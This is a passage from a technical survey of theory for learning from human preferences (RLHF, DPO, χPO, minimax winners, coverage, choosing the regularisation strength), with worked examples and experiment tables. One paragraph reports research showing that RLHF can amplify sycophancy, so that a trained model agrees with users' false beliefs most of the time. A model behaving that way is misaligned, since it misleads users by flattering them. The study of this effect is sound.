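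r(A) − r(B) = 1, r(B) − r(C) = 1, r(C) − r(A) = 1.

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3, so no such reward exists. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and both RLHF and DPO return the reference policy.

Cycles can arise even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of the labellers assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, another third assign them to B, C and A, and the rest to C, A and B. Each labeller follows Bradley–Terry exactly, but together they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 53% of the time.

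Disagreement among labellers can also violate Bradley–Terry without creating a cycle. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 4, 2 and 0, and half of the labellers follow Bradley–Terry while the other half answer at random. Then 69% prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry, those two figures imply that 83% prefer A to C, but only 74% do. The link function, which turns a reward difference z into a choice probability, is also wrong here, because the true link is 1/4 + σ(z)/2 instead of σ(z).

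The model can fit people's choices perfectly and still yield an undesirable reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses labellers who favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. The fitted reward reproduces this bias, and optimisation amplifies it. If 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer to the correct one, the fitted reward difference is 0.41. With a reference policy that gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy agrees with the user 98% of the time. The bounds on the reward gap don't count this as a loss, because they treat the reward behind people's choices as the true one.

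### Measuring the violation with the triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model. Let f(a,b) be the true log odds that people prefer a to b. For three responses to the same prompt, the curl is

curl(a,b,c) = f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a).

For a reward difference, the terms cancel, so the curl is zero. The triangle-curl I is the squared curl averaged over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that generated the data. Wills and colleagues prove that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

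In the cycle, suppose the data contain A, B and C equally often. Three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the curl is then 3 or −3, depending on the order. If a response repeats, the curl is zero. So I = (2/9) · 9 = 2.

The triangle-curl limits how well any reward can predict people's choices. The excess risk of a reward is its expected logistic loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. For the best reward in a class, it is at most

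(1/8) · (mean squared distance to the best reward differences) + I/24.

The "best reward differences" are those closest to the true log odds in mean square when any reward is allowed. The first term is approximation error, which a larger class can reduce. The second is structural misspecification, which depends only on the preferences. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between q and 1 − q, the excess risk is also at least q²I/6, so the structural error can't be an artefact of the proof. For the 73% cycle, with rewards that keep predicted probabilities in that range, this lower bound is 0.024 and the true excess risk is 0.074. The lower bound would be 0.066 if the proof used q(1 − q) to bound the curvature of the loss instead of the smaller q².

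The table shows the upper bound applied to three examples. In each, the three responses appear equally often in the data, and any reward is allowed. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the fitted reward favours the response people choose, with ties counted as half.

| Preferences | Triangle-curl | Bound I/24 | Actual excess risk | Accuracy lost by the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle with 73% majorities | 2.0 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.15 |
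| Cycle with 90% majorities | 9.7 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Half the labellers answer at random | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0 |

Random answers violate Bradley–Terry far less than a cycle does, and the best fit still ranks every pair correctly.

With a finite dataset, there is also estimation error. For a neural network whose scores are clipped to lie between −B and B, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

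approximation error + I/24 + 8ℜ + 2 log(1 + e^(2B)) · √( log(2/δ)/(2n) ).

The term ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network's scores can fit random signs. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term falls below the 0.083 from the 73% cycle after about 5,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data can't reduce the bound much unless ℜ is still large.

The approximation error is harder to judge. The proven bound on it shrinks roughly like (depth × width)^(−4s/d), where d is the number of inputs that describe the prompt and response, and s ≤ 1 measures how smooth the best reward is. With d = 1,000 and s = 1, this factor is still 0.95 when the network's depth times width is a million. So the theorem separates the sources of error, but it doesn't show that the approximation error is small for networks of practical size.

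### Accuracy is not reward

Wills and colleagues show that the lost accuracy is at most √(2 · excess risk). For the 73% cycle, this bound is 0.38, while the actual lost accuracy is 0.15. The best fit under the logistic loss ties all three responses and is right half the time. This is below the highest accuracy a reward can achieve, since a reward that ranks A above B and B above C is right 55% of the time.

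For a DPO policy, accuracy measures whether training raised the odds of the preferred response over the other one, relative to the reference policy. These odds can rise even when both responses become less likely, and the preferred response may still be the less likely of the two. High accuracy on pairs from the data therefore doesn't guarantee good answers. The theorem also doesn't bound the reward gap, which can't be computed when preferences form a cycle because there is no true reward.

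### Reducing the variance of a wrong model

Even if a wrong model is unavoidable, some of its error is due to chance. In the cycle, the best fit is a tie only because the three pairs are equally common. If a sample happens to contain more A–B comparisons than others, the fitted reward ranks A above B. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduce this kind of error with variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*.

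VRPO uses two things that the standard methods ignore. The first is the reference policy's ability to generate any number of fresh response pairs. The second is an auxiliary model of preferences, which learners train beforehand and which need not be based on a reward. Write ℓ for the usual loss on a labelled pair, and ℓ_aux for the loss on a pair averaged over the labels that the auxiliary model predicts. VRPO minimises the average over the data of

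ℓ(pair, label) − ℓ_aux(pair) + E_fresh[ ℓ_aux(fresh pair) ].

If the reference policy generated the data, the second and third terms cancel on average. VRPO and the standard method therefore both estimate θ̄, the best parameters in the wrong model class. In any one sample, however, the two terms correct for over- or under-represented pairs. The final policy still comes from the simple reward-based model, so the more complex auxiliary model doesn't complicate policy training.

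In the cycle with 73% majorities, 21% of the variance in the loss's gradient at the best fit comes from which pairs are sampled, and the rest comes from the labels. With a perfect auxiliary model, VRPO removes the variance from sampling pairs, which reduces variance as much as collecting 27% more comparisons would. With 90% majorities, it removes 64% of the variance. If the reward model is correct, sampling pairs adds no variance for VRPO to remove, because the expected gradient at the best fit is zero for every pair.

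Ye and colleagues prove that the covariance of the estimated parameters falls by a term of order 1/n, up to two error terms. One is of order n^(−3/2). The other is proportional to the auxiliary model's squared worst-case error divided by n, so it can cancel the reduction unless the auxiliary model becomes accurate as n grows. If the reward model is correct, VRPO still converges to the right parameters when either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is accurate.

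Their final theorem writes the expected reward gap as

gap at θ̄ + trace( Var(θ̂) · (−∇²J(θ̄)) ) + an error of order n^(−3/2),

where θ̂ are the estimated parameters and J is the expected true reward. The first term comes from the wrong model, and VRPO doesn't change it. Lower variance reduces the second term if the expected reward curves downwards around θ̄. The expansion also needs the slope of J at θ̄ to be negligible, since otherwise the small bias in θ̂, which is of order 1/n as well, could matter as much as its variance. A wrong model guarantees neither property, because θ̄ minimises a prediction loss and needn't maximise the reward. The theorem therefore relies on regularity conditions beyond those for the variance result.

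### An unknown link function

If a reward explains people's choices but the link isn't logistic, a learner can estimate the link along with the policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the probability of preferring a to b is Φ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) for some unknown increasing link function Φ.

When the link function Φ is unknown, the data can't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and stretching Φ to match leaves all choice probabilities the same. With a fixed β, the best regularised policy depends on that scale. Kallus therefore changes the objective to maximise the reward subject to a fixed limit on divergence from the reference policy, which gives the same policy at any scale.

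In the example with random answers, if the true rewards are 4, 2 and 0 and all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry fits rewards of about 1.26, 0.63 and 0. The relative spacing is right, but the scale is about a third of the true one. At a fixed β, the policy therefore moves too little, as if β were three times larger. Using a divergence budget instead of a fixed β avoids this error. If the true rewards are 4, 3 and 0, the lower gap should be three times the upper one, but in the fit it is only 2.4 times as large. A budget doesn't correct this error, so the learner has to estimate the link.

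With at least three responses per prompt and enough variety among them, the data determine the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt. This is because reward differences must add up around every triangle of responses, a rule that preference cycles violate. Suppose two candidate rewards rank all pairs the same way, so that each difference under one is an increasing function m of the difference under the other. Since both sets of differences must add up, m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and only a linear m satisfies this. The argument fails with two responses per prompt because there are no triangles.

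Kallus proposes three methods. The table lists how the policy error shrinks. The last column is for one example of a very flexible policy class and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Treatment of the link | Simple class | Flexible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiled (PSPO) | Picks the most likely increasing link for each policy | No proven rate | No proven rate |
| Orthogonalised (OSPO) | Estimates the link by regression for each policy | √(log n/n) | n^(−1/4) |
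| Ranking (RSPO) | Uses only the order of the implicit reward differences | √(log n/n) | n^(−1/12) |

In OSPO, an error in the estimated link affects the policy only through products of small errors, so a moderately accurate regression is enough. Its objective has the same value for a reward and its negative, so a separate check against the labels has to determine the sign. RSPO avoids the regression by comparing pairs with other pairs. Its practical version replaces the step-shaped loss with a logistic one, which the theorem doesn't cover and which makes the method sensitive to the link again.

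The theorems bound the distance between the learned policy and the best one, with a constant that isn't explicit. They also assume that every response the reference policy can give has at least some fixed probability ε. For 100-token responses from a language model, ε could be as small as 10^(−470), so the guarantees are more convincing for small sets of responses. No choice of the link function Φ can reproduce a cycle of preferences, because an increasing Φ orders the responses by their reward.

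### Policies that win against any opponent

Without a reward, a learner can still ask how often one policy's responses beat another's. Let

ℓ(π,π′) = E[ 2P(a ≻ b) − 1 ], with a from π and b from π′.

This is the payoff of π in a game against π′. It is 1 if people always prefer the responses from π, −1 if they never do, and 0 if the two policies are evenly matched. The minimax winner is the policy with the best payoff against its strongest opponent:

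π_MW = argmax_π min_π′ ℓ(π,π′).

The payoff it guarantees is the value of the game, which is 0 here because an opponent can always copy the policy. The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from this ideal:

DG(π) = max_q ℓ(q,π) − min_q ℓ(π,q) = 2 max_q ℓ(q,π).

The two expressions are equal because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the 73% cycle, a policy that always answers A has a duality gap of 0.92 and loses to one that always answers C. The minimax winner gives each response a third of the time and has a gap of zero.

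### Covering the winner is not enough

Under Bradley–Terry, pessimistic methods only need the data to cover the comparator. Huang and colleagues prove that the corresponding condition is not enough for general preferences, even if the learner knows that one of just two preference functions is correct.

Their example has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives A half the time and B half the time, and never gives C or D. In the general version, it can also give C. People are indifferent among A, B and C, and only comparisons with D distinguish the two cases.

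| Comparison | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | Tie | D always wins |
| B against D | D always wins | Tie |
| C against D | C always wins | D always wins |

Always answering A is a minimax winner in case 1, and always answering B is one in case 2, both with a coverage coefficient of 2. But D never appears in the data, so the two cases produce identical datasets. Always answering A has a duality gap of 2 in case 2, as does always answering B in case 1. Always answering D doesn't help either, because C beats it in case 1.

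Mixing the responses can't solve the problem, because the duality gaps in the two cases add up to at least 1 for any policy. Every method therefore has an expected gap of at least 1/2 in one of the cases, however many comparisons it uses. The best compromise gives B half the time, and C and D a quarter of the time each. Huang and colleagues state a weaker bound of 1/8, which is enough for their conclusion.

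A policy's quality depends on its result against its strongest opponent, and the data may not cover that opponent's responses. Unilateral coverage solves this problem by requiring the data to cover every pair in which one response comes from the minimax winner and the other from any policy. Under this condition, an iterative version of χPO has a duality gap of order 1/√n.

### How a KL penalty restores a guarantee

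*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a 1/n rate for general preferences under what it calls single-policy coverage. This seems to contradict the impossibility theorem, but the two results concern different games. In the KL-regularised game, the value of π₁ against π₂ is

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β · KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β · KL(π₂‖π_ref).

The opponent minimises this value, so it is also penalised for deviating from the reference policy. In the four-response example, it would incur an infinite penalty for using D, because the reference policy never produces D. The comparisons the learner is missing therefore don't matter.

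The penalty also protects against responses that are merely rare. Suppose the reference policy gives D once in 1,000 times, D always beats the learned policy, and every other response beats it half the time. The table shows the opponent's best reply and its gain, after the penalty, over winning half the time.

| β | Opponent's use of D | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.014 |
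| 0.05 | 96% | 0.16 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.50 |

The proof uses the same limit on probability ratios as in the Bradley–Terry case. Because preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the equilibrium policy, the learned policy and every best reply stay within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy. The data therefore only have to cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, and the coverage coefficient is 1 if that policy generated the data. "Single-policy coverage" here means coverage of the reference policy, not of the minimax winner.

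The guarantee is expensive, however. The theorem requires

n ≥ (8/β) · ( e^(2/β) + (4/β²) e^(8/β) ) · C · log(N/δ) / (target gap),

where C is the coverage coefficient and N the number of candidate preference functions. With C = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and a target gap of 0.01, this is 160 million comparisons at β = 1 and nearly 4 trillion at β = 0.5. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the corresponding theorem needs 200,000 and 3 million. Most of the difference comes from the factor e^(8/β), which the proof needs to control the opponent's best reply. Approaching the minimax winner of the game without a penalty would require a small β, for which the bound is useless.

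Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, also obtain a 1/n rate without pessimism, but they assume unilateral coverage instead of deriving coverage from the penalty. Their learner fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game. The loss is quadratic in the estimation error, as in the fast-rate proofs for rewards. Earlier pessimistic proofs for this game bounded the loss linearly in that error, which gave only a 1/√n rate. Zhang and colleagues also replace the exact equilibrium with T rounds of self-play, which adds an error of order 1/√T. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the 1/n rate to games with several steps, also under unilateral coverage.

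Unilateral coverage is a demanding assumption for a language model because the deviating player may use any policy, including one that always gives the rarest response. If the learner can't generalise from one response to another, the coefficient is as large as under all-policy coverage. Zhang and colleagues' version allows for such generalisation, so a class of preference functions with few features could still have a moderate coefficient.

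## Choosing the regularisation strength and the sample size

Before training on preferences, a developer has to choose β and decide how many comparisons to pay for. An upper bound on the reward gap can guide both choices. The bound for χPO is a convenient example because its three terms, for statistical error, regularisation and over-optimisation, depend on β in different ways. With L for the logarithm of the class size and the other constants set to 1, the bound is

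√(CL/n) + βC + L/(βn),

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient.

### Minimising the bound over β

Only the last two terms depend on β, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

β = √(L/(nC)).

Each of the three terms is then √(CL/n), so the bound is 3√(CL/n).

Suppose L = 10, which corresponds to about 22,000 candidates, and n = 100,000. For C = 100, the best β is 0.001 and the bound is 0.3. For C = 4, the best β is 0.005 and the bound is 0.06. The best β is smaller for the worse-covered comparator because the penalty on moving to the comparator grows with C, while the over-optimisation term does not depend on C.

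The choice of β need not be precise. If β is k times its best value, the bound becomes (1 + k + 1/k)√(CL/n). Setting β too high or too low by a factor of 2 makes the bound 17% larger, and a factor of 10 makes it 3.7 times as large.

### When the coverage coefficient is unknown

The best β depends on C, which a developer usually doesn't know. As a fallback, Huang and colleagues suggest β = √(L/n), which doesn't depend on C and equals 0.01 in the example.

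| C | Best β | Bound at the best β | Bound at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.0022 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 1.11 |

With the fallback, the bound grows in proportion to C instead of √C. The bound is only slightly looser for C = 4, but for C = 100 it exceeds 1, so it is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

Even a rough idea of C helps to choose β. A developer who believes that C lies between 4 and 100 can use the geometric mean, 20, and set β to 0.0022. The bound is then 0.074 if C is 4 and 0.37 if C is 100, each 23% above the best value for that C.

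Huang and colleagues also prove that, when the policies come from a class of reward functions, a single β* gives the tuned guarantee against every comparator at once. Tuning β for a given comparator ensures that the learned policy's true reward is at least the comparator's true reward minus 3√(CL/n), where C is specific to that comparator. If β is tuned for the comparator with the highest such bound, the learned policy also meets the bound for every other comparator.

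Suppose one policy has a reward of 0.6 and C = 4, and another has a reward of 0.8 and C = 100. With 100,000 comparisons, their guaranteed values are 0.54 and 0.50, so the best choice is the β that suits the first policy, 0.005. With a million comparisons, the guaranteed values are 0.58 and 0.71, so the best choice is the β that suits the second, 0.0003. Ten times as much data lowers the best β by a factor of 16 because the policy with the higher reward now has the better guarantee, despite its poorer coverage.

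Finding β* this way requires knowing the true reward and the coverage of every policy, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to select it from the data. Holding back some of the comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because they test the fitted reward on the reference policy's responses, while over-optimisation happens on responses that policy rarely gives. A developer who can collect new labels can do better by training with several values of β and having people compare the resulting policies' answers. If each value is twice the last, one of them is within a factor of √2 of the best, which loosens the bound by at most 4%.

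### From a target loss to a number of comparisons

Setting 3√(CL/n) equal to a target loss ε and solving for n gives

n = 9CL/ε²,

and the best β at that sample size is ε/(3C). Under the fallback rule, the requirement is L(1 + √C + C)²/ε² instead. The table uses L = 10 and a target of 0.1.

| C | Comparisons with the best β | Comparisons with β = √(L/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36,000 | 49,000 |
| 20 | 180,000 | 650,000 |
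| 100 | 900,000 | 12 million |

Halving the target quadruples every entry. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles it, since L is a logarithm.

These figures are far too optimistic as guarantees because they leave out the constants. With the constants in Huang and colleagues' theorem, the best β is 16V·e^(2R)·√(L/(nC)), where R is the reward range and V bounds the differences in implicit reward. For R = 1 and V = 2, this is 236 times the simplified value, so with C = 100 and 100,000 comparisons, β would be 0.24 instead of 0.001, and the bound on the gap would be 114. Reaching a gap of 0.1 with C = 4 would take 5.2 billion comparisons instead of 36,000.

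The theorem's constants cover the worst case, and the simplified formula sets its constants to 1 without justification, so neither gives a recommended value of β. The scaling is more useful because it suggests how to adjust a β that already works. If some β works well with 10,000 comparisons, a reasonable place to start the search with a million comparisons of the same kind is a tenth of that value, or lower if the extra data make it feasible to target a less well covered policy.

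The scaling also belongs to the mixed penalty. In the four-response example, DPO fails if β shrinks like 1/√n.

### DPO and RLHF in the linear model

DPO does have a 1/√n rule under stronger assumptions. In the linear model that Nika and colleagues study, DPO's reward gap is at most about

βK + d_P/(βn),

where d_P is the number of policy features and K is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy. The best β is √(d_P/(Kn)), which makes the bound 2√(K·d_P/n). Nika and colleagues leave K out and recommend a β of order √(d_P/n).

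Ignoring K loosens the bound less than ignoring C does. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1%, C is 100, but K is only log 100, or 4.6. With 4,096 features and 10 million comparisons, the simple rule, which ignores K, gives β = 0.020 and a bound of 0.113. The best β is 0.0094, which gives a bound of 0.087.

A coverage factor multiplies the statistical term in this bound, and the best β grows with the square root of that factor. The factor depends on how much the compared responses differ in the least-covered direction, so a developer can calculate it from the features of the sampled pairs instead of guessing. In exchange, the data must cover every direction, including those that don't matter for the best policy.

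Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF can effectively set β to zero, and so avoid any loss from regularisation, because its statistical term, √(d_R/n) for d_R reward features, doesn't contain β. This advice also depends on good coverage. If only one comparison gives information about some feature, the coverage factor can be as large as √n, and the bound then doesn't shrink with more data. Zhu and colleagues' linear counterexample shows that plain maximum likelihood can fail in this way.

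A small β can also slow training. In the same analysis, the optimisation error of DPO after t steps of gradient descent is of order (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t, so reducing it by a factor of e takes about n/β steps. For n = 100,000, that is 500,000 steps at β = 0.2 and 5 million at β = 0.02. Nika and colleagues note that convergence remains exponential when β is of order 1/√n, but the number of steps still grows.

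### When the penalty is part of the goal

A developer who wants a small regularised gap can't tune β this way, because the gap is defined in terms of β. Raising β would shrink the gap partly by changing what counts as a good policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time. That response has reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The table shows how β changes the problem.

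| β | Best regularised policy's use of the best response | Its largest probability ratio, C | Regularised gap of the reference policy | Reward gap left with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 6.9 | 0.021 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 60 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.6 | 0.53 | 0.004 |

At β = 1, the untrained reference policy already has a regularised gap below 0.01. A developer with that target therefore needs no data, but the resulting model almost never gives the best response.

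The required sample size depends on β both directly and through the coverage coefficient C. For finite problems with S prompts and A responses, where the learner observes rewards, Ji and colleagues' rate implies that reaching a target ε below β takes about SAC/(βε) samples. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies this by about 370 in the example, a factor of 10 from β itself and 37 from C. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, show the coverage coefficient's dependence on the regularisation parameter with a subscript. For problems with H steps and observed rewards, their pessimistic method needs data of order H⁷SAC/(βε), while the version without pessimism has an additional factor of e^(H(H+1)/β). With two steps, that factor is about 400 at β = 1 and 160,000 at β = 0.5.

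Their theorem allows the data to come from a policy other than the reference policy, which gives a developer another way to reduce the sample size. In the example with β = 0.1, if another model gives the best response 10% of the time, using its responses lowers C from about 100 to about 10. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for learning from comparisons. For any method that uses a fixed dataset, the worst-case expected KL divergence between the best regularised policy and the learned one is at least of order min{C/n, 1/d²}, where d is the dimension of the problem. Here too, if the responses came from a different language model, C measures how well that model covers the best regularised policy.

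Whether β should change as the number of comparisons n grows depends on the target. If the target is the regularised gap, β expresses how much reward a developer would give up to stay near the reference policy. More comparisons are no reason to change it, and the gap can eventually shrink like 1/n. If the target is reward alone, the penalty only protects against errors in the fitted reward. These errors shrink with more data, so β should be reduced as well.

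Keeping β fixed as the sample grows would waste much of the new data. In the χPO example with C = 4, suppose a developer sets β to 0.005 for 100,000 comparisons and later has 10 million. If β stays the same, the bound falls from 0.06 to 0.022, and the regularisation term prevents it from ever falling below 0.02. Lowering β to 0.0005 reduces the bound to 0.006. At this smaller β, the fast rate on the regularised gap is not much help, because the crossover to the slow rate occurs when β is of order 1/√n.

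### Choosing a divergence instead of β

The divergence budget that Kallus uses in place of a fixed β also lets a developer choose the strength after training. For a KL budget κ, the adjusted policy is

π_s(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x)^(1−s) · π̂(a|x)^s.

This multiplies every log ratio between the trained policy π̂ and the reference policy by s. The divergence rises with s, so a one-dimensional search finds the value of s at which the average divergence over held-out prompts equals κ, without using any labels.

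In the earlier example with two responses and 6 wins in 10, training with β = 0.5 gave the winning response probability 0.69 and a KL divergence of 0.08. If the KL budget is 0.2, the search finds s = 1.75, which raises the probability to 0.81. Retraining with β = 0.5/1.75 ≈ 0.29 would give the same policy, so a developer can try many strengths after a single training run.

With m held-out prompts, the search adds an error to the policy of order √(log(m/δ)/m) divided by the variance of the implicit reward. Ignoring other constants, the square root is about 0.035 for 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05. The variance matters because it is hard to tell from a policy that has barely moved from the reference which direction to move it further. Kallus also considers imposing the budget during training, but the error then depends on the complexity of the whole policy class, whereas the search after training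 adjusts only one number.

Sampling from the adjusted policy is harder for a language model, because the formula applies to whole responses. Kallus proposes applying the same weights to the two models' scores for each next token. For s = 1.75, the combined score is 1.75 times the trained model's score minus 0.75 times the reference model's. This shortcut ignores how each token changes the total weight of the possible continuations, so it is accurate only when that weight varies little between plausible tokens.

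Choosing the KL budget κ remains a matter of judgement. The theory compares the learned policy with the best policy within the budget, so it doesn't show whether a larger κ would have given a better policy. A KL budget doesn't replace pessimism where coverage is poor.

### Weighting ratings against rankings

When comparisons come with ratings, a developer has to decide how much to trust them. In a method called rating DPO (RDPO), Viano and colleagues subtract a multiple of the rating gap from the implicit reward difference inside the DPO loss:

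−Σ log σ( β·(difference in log ratios) − w·(rating gap) ).

They write w as β/β₁. With w = 0 this is DPO, and a larger w makes the policy follow the ratings more closely.

Let E_rate be the mean squared error of the rating gaps as estimates of the true reward differences, and E_rank the bound on the corresponding error when learning from choices alone. The theorem sets w = E_rank/E_rate, and the regularised gap is then at most of order

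√( C_max · min{E_rank, E_rate} ).

The combined method is therefore as good as the better of the two sources, up to a constant. It weights each source in inverse proportion to its squared error, as is usual when averaging two noisy measurements. If E_rank is 0.16 and E_rate is 0.04, the ratings get four times the weight of the choices. If the two errors were independent, the combined squared error would be 0.032, slightly below that of the ratings alone.

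The best weight changes with the sample size, and ratings are most useful when there are few comparisons. E_rank shrinks like 1/n, but the error in the ratings may be systematic and stay the same. If the figures above apply to 10,000 comparisons, with a million, E_rank is 0.0016 and w falls from 4 to 0.04.

Changing w also changes the effective strength of the penalty, which is β/(1 + w) because the policy follows two rewards of similar size instead of one. The theorem uses this effective strength in the regularised gap. With β = 0.1, it is 0.02 for w = 4 and 0.096 for w = 0.04. To keep it at 0.1 for w = 4, a developer would have to raise β to 0.5.

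Neither error is known in practice. Viano and colleagues suggest keeping DPO's usual β of 0.1 and tuning β₁. They tried five values on one model with 7 billion parameters and used the best, 0.1, for two others of similar size. When they swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the training pairs, performance fell quickly with β₁ = 0.025 and hardly at all with β₁ = 0.1. They attribute the difference to trust in the ratings. But if β was 0.1 in both cases, the effective penalty was also weaker with β₁ = 0.025 (0.02 instead of 0.05), which may have contributed to the faster drop.

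RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair. The joint fit of ratings and choices described earlier can use pairs without a rating gap, and it still did better than DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

### Which pairs to label

Many developers generate N responses, select the best one, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others, instead of labelling two independent draws from the reference policy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, examine how N should depend on the number of labelled pairs.

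A larger N makes each pair more informative about the ranking. In a simplified version where the rejected response is a fresh random draw, a response at the 90th percentile of quality is chosen over one at the 50th in 64% of the pairs that contain both when N = 2, and in 98% when N = 8. In general, the difference in fitted reward between two responses grows linearly with N, so it takes a larger estimation error to reverse their order.

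The drawback of a larger N is fewer comparisons between mediocre responses. The best of N responses is below the median with probability 1/2^N, so both responses in a pair are below it 12.5% of the time for N = 2 and 0.2% for N = 8. The guarantee on ranking accuracy contains an error term proportional to 1/(N²λ), where λ measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test pairs. λ can shrink exponentially as N grows.

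Pukdee and colleagues conclude that N should be large when labels are scarce and small when they are plentiful. In a synthetic test with 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points above that of N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model providing the labels, a larger N helped when there were few pairs, but a smaller N was never more accurate. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses.

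A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of several responses almost as easily as the better of two, which may be true of images but is less likely for long texts. If people compare responses two at a time, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would require about 31,000 judgements, almost four times the 8,192 needed for ordinary pairs. Pukdee and colleagues state that a tournament needs at most log₂N pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

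The source of the responses also matters, because two responses are easier to rank if many of the generated responses fall between them in quality. For example, a developer could generate more mediocre responses to separate harmful ones from acceptable ones. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it.

These results measure how often the fitted reward ranks two responses correctly, but not the effect on the trained policy. In the simplified version, if no single response is very likely, the fitted reward approaches (N − 1) times the logarithm of a response's quality percentile, plus a constant. Going from N = 2 to N = 8 therefore multiplies all reward differences by seven. At the same β, the policy moves as far from the reference as it would at N = 2 with β one seventh as large, so a developer who changes N has to retune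 β or use a divergence budget.

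## Simulations and language-model experiments

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward, so they can calculate the gap exactly and see how fast it shrinks. In the earlier example with two responses, β = 0.5 and a true reward difference of 1, the expected regularised gap is about 0.53/n for large n. On logarithmic axes this is a line of slope −1, whereas a slow rate would give a slope of −1/2.

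Nobody knows the true reward for a language model's answers to open-ended requests, so researchers usually ask a second language model, the judge, which of two answers is better. They then report the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent. A win rate can show that one method does better than another or that quality falls during training. It can't confirm that suboptimality shrinks at a rate such as 1/n, or separate the quality of the answers from the judge's biases.

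### Simulations with a known reward

Barla and colleagues tested their ensemble method, PEPO, on a problem with one prompt and 20 responses. The best response has a mean reward of 2.9 and the others have a mean of 1. PEPO found the best response in all five repetitions at every ensemble size they tried, and did best with three policies. Larger ensembles learned more slowly because each policy gets a smaller share of the data, as the theory predicts. But the theorem's recommended ensemble size for this problem is 32 policies at δ = 0.05, about ten times the size that performed best.

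A second simulation has three responses with mean rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The data policy, which generates the comparisons, gives the best response 93% of the time and the others 4% and 3%. The policy that always gives the best response therefore has a coverage coefficient of 1.08, while the all-policy coefficient is at least 33. When the data policy was also the reference policy, PEPO and χPO both beat DPO, as the coverage bounds suggest.

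Barla and colleagues then switched to a reference policy that gives one of the worse responses 99.95% of the time, and set β to 0.001. DPO and χPO failed, while PEPO found the best response once it had enough data. They argue that χPO failed because it treats the best response as uncertain when the reference policy rarely gives it. But χPO would fail here even with the exact mean rewards, because its penalty limits probability ratios so tightly that the best policy under it gives the best response only 12% of the time. With β ten times smaller, the best policy would give that response almost always. The simulation shows the harm in measuring the penalty from the wrong policy, but provides little evidence about how χPO handles uncertain rewards.

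### Chi-squared and KL penalties on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between pairs of summaries. Both methods started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against a fixed baseline. The table shows win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

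| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO collapses when β is small, in line with the theory. χPO changes much less, although its one clear decline is at the larger β, where the theory predicts less over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over a hundredfold range of β, but the table covers only one order of magnitude.

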